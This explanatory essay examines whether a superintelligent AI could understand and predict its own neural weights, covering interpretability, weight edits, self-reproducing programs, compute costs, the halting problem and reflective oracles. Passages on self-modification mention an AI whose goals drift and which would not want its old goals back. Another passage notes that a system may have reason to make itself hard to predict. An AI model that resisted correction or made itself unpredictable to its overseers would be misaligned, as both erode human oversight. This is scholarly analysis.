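# Whether a superintelligent system could fully understand and predict its own neural weights

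## What it would mean for a network to understand and predict itself

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks. What a network computes depends on its weights, which are numbers, sometimes hundreds of billions of them. An automatic process called training sets their values. A superintelligent system, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including AI research, might try to improve itself by changing its own weights. To do so reliably, it would need to know what each change would do. How well it could know this depends on its self-transparency, the degree to which a system can know how it works and what it will do.

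### Weights, activations and training

A very small network is enough to show the parts. Suppose that a bank uses one to decide on loans, and that it receives two numbers about each applicant: yearly income and debt, in thousands of dollars. Between input and output sit two units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies income by one weight and debt by another, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by a further weight and adds up the results to get a score. The bank lends if the score is above zero. With the six weights 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, the whole calculation is:

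- neuron 1 = max(0, income − debt)
- neuron 2 = max(0, debt − income)
- score = neuron 1 − neuron 2

For an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30, neuron 1 has the value 20 and neuron 2 has the value 0. The score is 20, so the bank lends. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the neurons' values, here 20 and 0, are called activations. The network computes new activations for each applicant using the same weights.

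Large models contain the same two kinds of number, weights and activations. *A Full Description of an LLM* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes one such model in detail. The model is Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights Meta has made available for anyone to download. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each. A text of 1,000 tokens thus produces about 16 million activations before the first of the model's 126 layers runs. A forward pass over that text takes about 810 trillion arithmetic operations and produces a set of probabilities for the next token.

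People choose the network's layout, the training data and the measure of error, and a procedure called gradient descent sets the weights. Training starts from random weights. For the loan network, a program would run the network on records of past loans and measure how far its scores were from the right answers. It would then calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error, move all the weights a little in the helpful direction, and repeat. Llama's weights were set this way, in training on 15.6 trillion tokens. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a paper on steering farm machinery, compares the weights to knobs that an optimiser turns, and observes that no one can explain why any single knob is set as it is.

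To make ordinary software, a programmer writes source code, with names for the quantities in it, and a compiler turns the code into the binary file that the machine runs. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chris Olah points out that training goes straight from an objective to the finished numbers, with no source code in between. The weights are like a binary file whose variables never had names, a comparison Olah develops at length in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Mechanistic interpretability, the field he helped to found, tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks.

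A single weight also has little meaning by itself. If we multiply both weights leading into neuron 1 of the loan network by ten and divide the weight leading out of it by ten, every applicant gets the same score as before. What a weight does depends on what the activations on either side of it represent, and no file lists that. Llama's entry for the word "right", for example, is just a list of 16,384 numbers that begins −0.00089, 0.0109, 0.0010, −0.0043.

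### Four things that understanding one's own weights can mean

Little about the six-weight network is hard to see, so a larger version is more instructive. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender whose network takes a hundred descriptors of each applicant as input. Suppose each descriptor is a yes or a no, and the network has a hundred neurons in the middle. It then has 10,100 weights, far fewer than any language model.

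In the weakest sense, understanding this network means having all its numbers. Anyone with the file has them, and an AI system with read access to its own weights would too. This is a small achievement because, as Yampolskiy remarks, an exact report of every weight is just another copy of the network. Soares took about two minutes to read out the first 32 numbers for "right". He estimated that reading the full entry would take more than seventeen hours and leave him "no wiser" about what the word means in the model.

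Knowing what the network will output for a given input is more useful, and the file is enough for this too. One enters the applicant's hundred answers, carries out about ten thousand multiplications and reads off the score. This is prediction by running, which means learning what a network does on an input by executing a copy of it on that input. An AI system could do the same with a frozen copy of itself, a stored duplicate that does not change while the system studies it. The result is exact, except that the software around a language model often picks the next token partly at random, so a run gives each token's probability but not which token will be picked. But the prediction takes as much computation as the behaviour it predicts, and it covers only one input. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a person working through a single token of Llama's output by hand would need over ten million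 years, and would still not know what the model had been "thinking".

Suppose now that the bank wants to know whether the network ever refuses one applicant and accepts another who differs only in living in a certain district. This question is about behaviour across inputs, and running the network is a poor way to answer it. A hundred yes-or-no descriptors allow 2^100 different applicants, about 10^30. At a billion forward passes a second, trying them all would take around 40 trillion years. Testing a random million would give good estimates of common behaviour, but would probably miss a pattern that affects one applicant in a billion. The bank may therefore not know the answer even though it has the file that determines it.

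The bank lacks prediction by explanation, which means learning what a network does from an account of its workings that takes less computation to use than running the network. The six-weight network has such an account. Its score is always income minus debt, since at most one of the two neurons is above zero at a time, so the bank lends exactly when income exceeds debt. This rule replaces the six weights and holds for every possible applicant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build their theory on this link between understanding and compression. In their theory, understanding a set of observations means having something shorter from which one can reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, the equation of an ideal pendulum, together with its starting position, replaces a record of its swings. They add that brevity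 is not sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but does not explain it. They describe a field in which researchers have every weight, can compute the output for any input and can intervene wherever they like, but still lack understanding. This description fits the hundred-descriptor network well.

A short account of a given network may not exist. Yampolskiy sees a dilemma in the loan case. An explanation that cites only the one or two most important descriptors is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them. An explanation that includes everything is accurate but useless. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, and Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, cites these decisions in *The Urgency of Interpretability* as a case where opacity legally bars the use of AI models.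 Olah is more hopeful that networks can be understood in principle. He points out that programmers can reverse-engineer a compiled operating system without trying every possible input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, though he expects reverse-engineering them to be at least as hard as it is for a large and complicated program.

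In one narrow case, we can already learn about a network's behaviour across inputs more efficiently by calculating from its weights than by running it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output over random inputs of plain layered networks, the same general kind as the loan network. The usual method runs the network on many samples and averages the results. The paper's method runs no samples. It starts from a statistical description of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer transforms it, tracking the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. The equivalent calculation for the six-weight network is easy, because the average score is average income minus average debt. For a network with n neurons per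 layer and a sufficiently strict error target, the method reduces computing time by a factor proportional to n compared with sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than a hundred times as efficient. The proof and these comparisons concern networks with random weights, as they are before training, and an average over inputs would not answer the bank's question about the district.

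In the most demanding sense, understanding a network's weights means knowing what a weight edit, a direct change to some of those weights, will do before making it. Two edits that each change one weight by one unit can have very different effects. In the six-weight network, changing the last weight from −1 to 0 removes neuron 2 from the score but changes no decisions. Applicants with more debt than income now score zero instead of a negative number, and the bank still refuses them. Changing the fifth weight from 1 to 0 instead removes neuron 1, so no score can rise above zero and the bank refuses everybody.

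A person who knew only the rule "lend when income exceeds debt" could not have told these edits apart, although the rule predicts every decision correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Predicting the effect of an edit requires some knowledge of those internal steps, because the edit changes them.

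In the hundred-descriptor network, the same problem cannot be solved by inspecting the weights by eye. If the bank wants to reverse one mistaken refusal, it can easily find a change of weights that does so, by gradient descent or by trial and error. But a weight that connects one descriptor to one neuron can affect the score of any applicant for whom that descriptor is a yes, which is half of all possible applicants. Some of their decisions may flip as well. A change in behaviour outside the target of an edit is called a side effect. The bank can make the edit on a copy and run test cases, but this only shows how the edit affects those cases. Success on them is weak evidence of understanding. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns, about recent experiments in which language models edited networks, that an edit that raises a test score may have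 been found by search.

### Why a system that edits itself needs foresight

A bad edit to a bank's model leads to bad loans until somebody notices. An agent that edits itself risks more, because it could damage the network it thinks with. The more obvious risk is that it loses abilities. The test suite *WeightBench* (2026) found that current language models lack the precision to repair or compress large networks by direct edits without severe collateral damage.

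The older worry is that a system could damage its goals by modifying itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasoned that a system with almost any goal has cause to improve itself, because a better algorithm would benefit it for the whole of its future. But a change that subtly altered its goals would last just as long, and the result could be very bad by the system's present standards. His example is an agent that loves books and, after a modification, wants to burn them. He concluded that such systems would want to understand themselves in detail before making changes. That would be hard for today's networks because, as Salib (2024) stresses in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, goals acquired in training are scattered across billions of weights that nobody can read.

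Lost goals are also harder to recover than lost abilities. An agent that has become worse at arithmetic can still see that it gets sums wrong and want its old weights back. An agent whose goals have shifted will judge the shift by its new goals and, as Salib notes, would not want to return to the old ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this point with a model in which the possibility of self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the resulting future by its current goals. To anticipate those consequences, the agent must know what an edit will do, and neither the list of weights nor the output on a given input provides that knowledge.

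### Two expectations

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares grant that present AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons, but predict that this will change as AIs get smarter. An AI might learn to read and edit its weights, or it might design a more comprehensible successor that can understand itself.

Others hold that no system, however capable, can fully understand itself. Yampolskiy argues that some of a superintelligent system's decisions will have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, even to the system itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek had earlier written of the human brain, in *The Sensory Order*, that producing a complete model of its own working is a task "that same brain can never accomplish". A common form of the objection is that a network would need to be larger than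 it is to represent all of itself, and that the larger network would then need a larger one still.

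## The cost of storing, running and reading a complete copy of oneself

### The regress objection

The regress objection rests on the assumption that a network keeps a model of itself inside its own weights. A complete model would have to describe all the weights, including the ones that store the model. Describing those would take up more weights, which the model would also have to describe, and so on without end.

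Hayek tried to prove more generally that any apparatus must be more complex than the things it explains. He treated explaining as a kind of classifying, and measured an object's complexity by the number of headings used to classify it. An apparatus that can tell all such objects apart needs a separate response for every combination of headings, so n yes-or-no headings require 2^n responses, or about a million for 20 headings. His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths although each object has only one. By this reasoning, only a more complex brain could explain ours in detail, and that brain could not explain itself either.

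Hayek measures an object's complexity by its number of headings, but an apparatus's complexity by its number of possible responses. A memory chip with n switches has n headings as an object, one for each switch, and 2^n possible states as an apparatus. By these measures the chip is far more complex than itself, so "more complex" cannot mean "larger" here. A second chip of the same size can hold an exact copy of everything on the first. Besides storage, Hayek required a model to represent how its parts would behave in many other situations. A copy of a network does this with no extra weights, because it responds to every input as the original would.

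Hayek thought that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose builders know how it works but cannot foresee its results. A frozen copy of a network, running on separate hardware, is a machine of this kind. His argument therefore applies only to predicting a network by explaining it, not to predicting it by running a copy.

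A newer version of the objection is specific to neural networks. Large networks seem to represent more features (properties of the input or of the computation) than they have neurons, with each neuron helping to represent several features. A description with a separate entry for every feature would then be larger than the network itself. On this view, interpreting one part at a time would not help, because the parts work only together. The usual reply is that researchers have already found circuits, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable piece of computation, and have studied them separately.

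Living things reproduce, so there must be a mistake in the same intuition when it seems to rule out machines that build copies of themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* illustrates the reasoning with factories. A factory that makes cars must be more complex than a car, since it needs the instructions for the car as well as robots and tools. By the same reasoning, a factory that makes copies of itself would have to be more complex than itself, which is impossible.

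### How a program can contain its own description

Anyone who tries to write a program that prints its own text soon meets the regress. A command that prints the first line is itself a line, so the program needs another command to print that one, and so on. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as in this English instruction:

Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

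Following the instruction produces an exact copy of it. The phrase inside the quotation marks describes only the half before the quotation marks. The reader can produce the second half by putting the same phrase in quotation marks, so that half needs no separate description.

The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* includes a version in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
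print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template named s, which is the text of the whole program with a gap, marked %r, where the template itself belongs. The symbol \n stands for a line break, and %% comes out as a single %. The second line fills the gap with the template in quotation marks and prints the result, which is the program's original two lines.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which extends this trick from printing a program's text to any other use of it. For any program M that takes the description of a program and an ordinary input x, there is a program Q that takes only x and does what M would do with Q's own description and x. If M counts the instructions in a description, for example, or searches it for errors, Q does the same to its own description.

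The University of Waterloo proof builds Q from three parts that run one after another: a printer, a program called R, and M. The printer contains the description of R and M as a fixed text, and all it does is write that text in front of the input. R is a short general-purpose program. When it finds the description of a program in front of it, it works out what a printer for that description would look like, and adds the description of this printer at the front. On input x, Q therefore runs as follows:

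1. The printer writes the description of R and M in front of x.
2. R reads this and adds the description of the printer. The text in front of x now describes the printer, R and M, which together are Q.
3. M starts, with the complete description of Q and the input x in front of it.

No part of Q contains a description of all of Q. The printer holds a description of the other two parts, R and M, and R reconstructs the printer from the printer's output. The stored text is about as long as the description of R and M, so Q is roughly twice as long as it would be without the printer. The factory argument fails for the same reason. A factory can hold one set of instructions, follow them to build the new factory, and then put a photocopy of them inside it.

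Neural networks can reproduce their own weights, but not well. A network cannot output all its weights at once, because every output neuron needs at least one weight of its own, as *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out. A final layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights but produces only 10 numbers. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, therefore trained a network to take the position of one weight as input and output that weight's value. The network had 20,100 weights to reproduce, and connecting that many possible input positions to 100 neurons takes about two million more numbers, which Chang and Lipson fixed at random and left out of the copy.

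Even so, the copy was poor. In one run, 100 rounds of training reduced the average error per weight only from 0.067 to 0.040. When Chang and Lipson also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, the two tasks interfered with each other, and training favoured digit recognition over copying. The regress objection has some force here, because a network that must store all its weights in those same weights has little room for anything else.

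An AI system has an easier option, which is to read its weights from the file on disk where they are stored. Programmers who write self-printing programs for fun consider it cheating for a program to open its own file and print it, but this is the obvious method for a system studying itself. The file does not grow when the system reads it.

### Fixed weights and running state

The file can be a complete description because the weights stay the same while the network runs. But the activations change with every token, and when a language model reasons about its activations, it produces new ones.

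Suppose a computer has n bits of memory in total. A full, uncompressed record of its current state would take all n bits, leaving no room for a program to use the record or for any other information about it. Writing the record would also change the state being recorded. A system therefore cannot hold a full, uncompressed record of its running state in its own memory and do anything else.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sketch a proof of a broader limit, that no process can be aware of itself. They define being aware of a process as observing it and having a predictive model of it. If this awareness were part of the process, the process would also have to be aware of the awareness, and so on without end. Finite resources cannot support an infinite chain, so they conclude that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. The argument assumes that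 each level of awareness requires further work that uses some minimum amount of resources. This assumption is false for descriptions, because a self-printing program can use one finite text to describe the whole program, including the part that does the describing. It is more plausible for live observation, where each act of observing is a new event. But the proof also assumes that awareness follows the process within a limited time, so it does not cover a system that examines old recordings of itself with no deadline.

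Such recordings are easy to make. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token has a list of 16,384 numbers after each of the 126 layers. Saving all these lists at two bytes per number takes about 4 megabytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. The text itself is a much shorter record, because the weights and the text so far determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The text already includes any randomly chosen tokens. A model can therefore recover its activations from an hour ago by running a frozen copy of itself on the same text. It will always be somewhat behind, because the recording doesn't include the activations the model uses to study it. This matters little for planning a weight edit, because the weights stay fixed while the system studies them.

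Time is a more practical constraint. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent that must decide whether to acquire more computing power. It could try to predict what it would do with the extra power by simulating a faster version of itself, but with only its present resources the simulation would run slowly, and the environment would keep changing in the meantime. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead learn an approximate model of itself from experience, just as it learns a model of its environment. He sees no circularity in this, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of itself and its environment.

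A frozen copy of the same size has a milder form of the problem. On equal hardware it runs at the same speed as the original, and the time hierarchy theorem, a result in complexity theory, rules out a shortcut that would work for every program. An agent may therefore get its prediction too late in the middle of a conversation, but when it is considering an edit, it can usually pause and run the copy first.

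### The arithmetic for a trillion weights

The resources needed to store, run and read a complete copy depend on the size of the network. Suppose it has a trillion (10^12) weights and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a consumer disk.

A computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to run the network on one token, or 2×10^12 operations in total. The same rule gives the 810 trillion operations that Llama needs for 1,000 tokens. Testing a copy of itself on a thousand questions of a thousand tokens each would take a system 2×10^18 operations, which a data centre that performs 10^20 operations a second could complete in a fiftieth of a second.

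If a network reads its own weights as text, reading them takes much more computation than running them. A number such as −0.00089 takes up several tokens. Assuming an average of four tokens per weight, the file is 4×10^12 tokens long. The network performs 2×10^12 operations on each token, so reading the file once takes about 8×10^24 operations. This total excludes attention, the part of the computation in which each token draws on the tokens before it.

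Training the network takes even more computation. Gradient descent takes about three times as many operations per token as a forward pass, because it must also work backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. If developers train the network on 20 tokens per weight, that is 2×10^13 tokens at 6×10^12 operations each, or 1.2×10^26 operations. One reading takes a fifteenth as many. The data centre from the last example would train the network in about two weeks and read it in 22 hours. For a fixed number of training tokens per weight, the ratio is the same for dense networks of any size, because doubling the number of weights quadruples the operations needed for both training and reading. Llama's developers used nearly 39 tokens per weight, so Llama could read itself with about a twenty-ninth of the operations used to train it.

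Attention requires too much computation for a model to read the whole file as a single text. With Llama's width and number of layers, attention takes about 8 million operations for each pair of tokens. A text of 4×10^12 tokens contains 8×10^24 pairs, so the total would be around 7×10^31 operations, more than half a million times the number used in training. In practice, feeding raw weights into a model's context becomes prohibitive at only a few million weights, according to *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026).

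The network can avoid most of this computation by reading the file in separate pieces. With pieces of 100,000 tokens, attention adds only about a fifth to the computation. But each of the 40 million pieces then contains just 25,000 weights. A single neuron in a network as wide as Llama can have 16,384 input weights, so one piece covers about one and a half neurons.

A system can also analyze its weights without reading them as text, by writing an ordinary program that searches the file for, say, the largest weights or the neurons with nearly identical inputs. A simple search takes about one operation per weight, or 10^12 operations, which is half the computation needed to run the network on a single token. Human researchers also write programs to process the weights and then look at the results, since nobody reads through billions of numbers.

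| What the system does | Operations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Scans every weight once with a simple program | 10^12 | less than a trillionth |
| Runs a copy on one token | 2×10^12 | less than a trillionth |
| Runs a copy on a billion tokens | 2×10^21 | 1/60,000 |
| Reads all weights as text, in pieces of 100,000 tokens | 10^25 | 1/12 |
| Trains the network from the beginning | 1.2×10^26 | 1 |
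| Reads all weights as one continuous text | 7×10^31 | 550,000 times as much |

### Sparse networks, parallel copies and outside hardware

Many large language models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. If the trillion-weight network used a twentieth of its weights at a time, the file would still take up 2 terabytes, but running a copy would take only 10^11 operations per token. Reading all the weights as text would take 4×10^23 operations, again not counting attention. How this compares with training depends on how many tokens the developers train on. If they use the same 2×10^13 tokens as before, training also takes a twentieth as many operations, so reading still takes a fifteenth as many as training. If they use only 20 tokens per active weight, training takes 3×10^23 operations, fewer than a single reading.

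Running copies in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the number of operations. A thousand copies could divide up the 40 million pieces of the dense network's file and read 40,000 each. They would not need a thousand times the memory, because many conversations can share one set of weights on the same hardware. If each copy wrote a 100-token note on every piece it read, the notes would total 4 billion tokens, and another copy could read them all with about a thousandth of the operations needed for the first reading.

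It is less clear that the notes would be useful. Hayek argued that we cannot fully explain a mind one process at a time, because each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others. Single weights also mean little on their own, so a copy that reads one and a half neurons' worth of numbers may have nothing useful to write down. The system would probably have to reread the file several times and compare pieces from different layers, and each further reading would take another twelfth of the compute used in training. But this does not mean that any one copy must hold everything at once, since a team of programmers can maintain an operating system that none of them has entirely in mind.

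The larger account required in the newer version of the regress objection can also be stored outside the network. If a full list of features and their connections took up a hundred times as much space as the weights, it would fill 200 terabytes of disks. The network would not have to grow, because it could look up the entries it needed. The account's size could still matter, because prediction by explanation would take less computation than running the network only if each question involved a small fraction of the entries.

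A system with a large data centre can therefore routinely store its weights, run copies of itself on billions of tokens and search the weight file with programs. It could also read every weight as text, at least in pieces, though this would take a great deal of computation. Reading the whole file as one text, or running a copy on every possible input, would take far too much. No amount of computing resources would let the system keep a full uncompressed record of its running state inside that state, but it does not need one to edit its weights.

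## Logical limits on a system that predicts its own output

A system with a frozen copy of itself and enough hardware can find out how it would answer almost any single question. But several proofs in logic and computer science seem to rule out complete self-prediction, however much hardware the system has. Most of them use the same short argument, in which a program looks up a prediction about itself and does the opposite.

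### Reversing a prediction

Suppose that an AI system must answer a question with yes or no, and that another program, the predictor, can work out the answer in advance. The system follows this procedure:

1. It runs the predictor on the question and a description of itself.
2. If the predictor outputs "yes", the system answers no.
3. If the predictor outputs "no", the system answers yes.

The prediction is wrong in both cases. A better predictor would not help, because the system would reverse that predictor's output too. The predictor can avoid a mistake only by never finishing, and then the system never answers. Step 1 requires no special insight, because any program can obtain its own description by the recursion theorem.

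Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's description as input, it concerns the diagonal entries, where a program receives its own description. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, put it into equations. Let A(S, i) be the prediction, 0 or 1, of what program S outputs on input i. Let R be a program that takes the description of any program p and outputs 1 − A(p, p), the reverse of what A predicts for p on its own description. Now give R its own description:

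- By the definition of R, R(R) = 1 − A(R, R).
- If A is always right, A(R, R) = R(R).
- Therefore R(R) = 1 − R(R), which is true of neither 0 nor 1.

So no program A can finish and be right for every program and every input. But for any program that always finishes, some predictor is always right. For R, one such predictor runs A and reverses the result, although it fails on another program built to reverse that predictor's output.

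The physicist Donald MacKay made a related point about people. Someone who reads and believes a prediction of their own choice can still choose otherwise. A revised prediction that allows for this reaction can fail in the same way once they read it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) calls such predictions an unusual sort of knowledge, because the person can make them false by learning them. According to Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, MacKay denied that his point was connected to the theorems of Gödel or Turing. His argument does differ from theirs in that it involves one person and one prediction, not a claim about all possible programs.

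If a system sees a prediction of its own output before producing it, whether the prediction can be correct depends on how the system reacts. When the output must be "yes" or "no", a system that always does the opposite of what it sees predicted makes either prediction wrong. If it always follows the prediction, either would be correct, and if it ignores predictions, exactly one would be. In general, a prediction that the system sees is correct only if it is a fixed point, meaning that seeing the prediction leads the system to produce the predicted output.

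### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing used a diagonal argument to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that applied it to the second program's own code, ran forever if the answer was "stops", and stopped if the answer was "runs forever".

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth derive the unpredictability of agents from this result. To find out whether a program M stops on an input W, they construct an agent that outputs 0 if M stops and 1 if it does not, and ask the supposed predictor which number it will output. No agent could do this, because if M ran forever, the agent would wait forever and never output 1. The argument works if the agent instead runs M on W and outputs 0 when M stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent will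 ever output 0 could solve the halting problem.

The same construction works for almost any kind of behaviour. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will delete a user's files would solve the halting problem. For any harmless program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then deletes the files. The new program deletes files exactly if M stops, so the checker would also tell us whether M stops. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a well-known consequence for AI, that no general procedure can recognise in advance every program that would harm people.

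These theorems rule out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. They allow a checker that sometimes outputs "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a definite answer. A system considering changes to itself can use such a checker and reject any change for which the result is "don't know", but it will then reject some changes that would have been safe.

### Single forward passes and open-ended agents

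The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern programs with no limit on memory or running time. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states. A program running on it without input or randomness must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^n steps. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever. With three bits of memory, it therefore takes at most eight steps to find out whether the program will stop. With a terabyte, the maximum is still finite, but it is a number with about 2.4 trillion digits.

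A forward pass is simpler because it always ends after a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so running the network settles any question about a single input. Questions about all inputs are also decidable, since the network accepts only finitely many. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and accepts texts of up to about 131,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^670,000 different texts. Trying them all would take more computation than anyone could carry out, but it is possible in principle, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's applies.

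An agent built on the same network is harder to predict. It runs the network thousands of times, writes notes to files, executes programs it has written, and may be able to rent more storage when it runs out. Suppose a mathematician asks it to test whole numbers one after another until it finds a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. Anyone predicting whether the agent will ever stop would have to settle the conjecture, and knowing every weight exactly would not be enough to do that. Tools also bring in outside information, such as search results, that the weights do not determine.

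Hibbard objects that no real agent has unlimited memory. He cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which implies that the universe can pass through at most 2^(10^124) different states in the next trillion years. Every question about a real agent is therefore decidable in principle. This is correct, but it doesn't help a large agent that needs an answer, because nothing in the universe could carry out a procedure with that many steps.

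The simplest diagonal argument still applies to finite systems. A system needs only one bit of memory to read a one-bit prediction of its output and then output the opposite bit. Any prediction shown to such a system will be wrong.

### Why no general shortcut exists

For some programs that are certain to finish, no method can predict the output on every input substantially faster than running the program. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem. For any reasonable time limit T(n), where n is the length of the input, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve within T(n) steps but that no program can solve in substantially fewer. In the standard model of a computer, "substantially fewer" means any limit f(n) for which f(n) × log f(n) grows more slowly than T(n).

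No predictor that always finishes within half a million steps can be right about every program that finishes within a million. This follows from a diagonal argument. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on the program's own description and reverse the result. That program would finish in a little over half a million steps, so the predictor should be right about it, but it would be wrong. A predictor that took slightly more than a million steps would escape the contradiction, because a program that ran it and reversed the result would exceed the million-step limit.

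A predictor that is right about every program of running time T therefore cannot take much less time than T. Prediction by explanation, which by definition takes less computation than running the network, cannot work for all programs, but it can still work for a great many. If a program counts to a billion and then prints 7, a reader can predict its output in seconds. The theorem does not identify which programs lack such shortcuts, so it leaves open whether trained networks do.

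### Predictors that keep their predictions to themselves

Aaronson replies that these arguments do not rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another agent, Bob. Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob. He notes that the time hierarchy theorem is nearly tight, since a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes n^2 steps. Alice must not tell Bob the prediction before he acts, but she can give it to him in a sealed envelope to open afterward, or send it encrypted and withhold the key until then. Aaronson suspects that reliable predictions of this sort would change Bob's view of himself as much as knowing them in advance would.

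Aaronson, writing about free will, regards the real obstacle to predicting a person as physical, because a predictor may be unable to gather enough information about the person's brain without destroying it. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because its weights are a digital file that anyone with access can copy exactly.

A frozen copy that never sees the prediction can therefore play the part of Bob. Suppose a system that reverses every prediction it sees runs a frozen copy of itself on a yes-or-no question Q, and the copy answers yes. This correctly predicts how the system answers Q by itself. If somebody then gives the system Q together with the prediction "yes", the input is different, and both the system and a frozen copy would answer no. By running copies on Q alone, Q with "yes" attached and Q with "no" attached, the system can learn exactly how it reacts to predictions,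 but it still cannot find a correct prediction to attach, because none exists.

This restriction is usually harmless for a system that plans a weight edit. The system must predict how the edited network will respond to customers' questions or programming tasks, and those inputs do not normally contain its earlier predictions. It would need to take more care if the edited network could read the system's notes, or if someone later trained the network on them.

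A system may also have a reason to make itself hard to predict. Hibbard illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so each gains by predicting the opponent and doing the opposite of what the opponent predicts. In his software experiments, each player learned the other's habits using a lookup table. The tables started at equal size, and a player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the players chose at random more often. A player who picks heads or tails with equal probability wins half the games on average against any opponent, however powerful.

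### Predictions in the form of probabilities

Some systems can be predicted correctly even when they see the prediction and react to it. Suppose a system takes less care on a test when it expects to do well, so that its score is 90 minus half the score it has seen predicted. A prediction of 80 would be wrong, because the system would then score 50, but a prediction of 60 would be right, since 90 − 30 = 60. If a system answers "no" when it sees "yes" predicted and "yes" when it sees "no" predicted, neither prediction can be right. A correct prediction becomes possible if predictions can be probabilities and the system answers "yes" with probability 1 − x when the predicted probability of "yes" is x. The prediction is then correct when x = 1 − x, which gives a probability of one half.

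Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, extend this idea to all programs. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe a reflective oracle as one that any program can ask whether a given program's probability of producing a given output is above or below some number p. The program being asked about may also consult the oracle. The oracle always answers correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when the two are equal.

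Consider a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output "yes", and then does whatever the oracle's answer makes less likely. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "more likely". The program then outputs "yes" with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

- If r is above one half, "yes" has a probability below one half. The oracle must then always answer "less likely", which would make r equal to 0.
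- If r is below one half, "yes" has a probability above one half. The oracle must then always answer "more likely", which would make r equal to 1.
- If r is exactly one half, "yes" also has a probability of one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The prediction "fifty per cent" is then correct even though the program has access to it, but it does not help predict what the program will do on a particular occasion. Programs that are not designed to contradict their predictions can get more informative answers. They can narrow down their own output probabilities to any precision by checking them against one half, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on.

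Wyeth and colleagues apply this to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. An ordinary planning agent works out the best sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future actions, as if it were observing another agent, and chooses the next action with the highest expected reward given those predictions. This looks circular because the choice depends on the self-prediction, which should itself account for such choices. To learn about itself, the agent must assign some probability to the strategy it actually follows. Catt and colleagues assumed this was possible but did not construct a class of strategies for which it held. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

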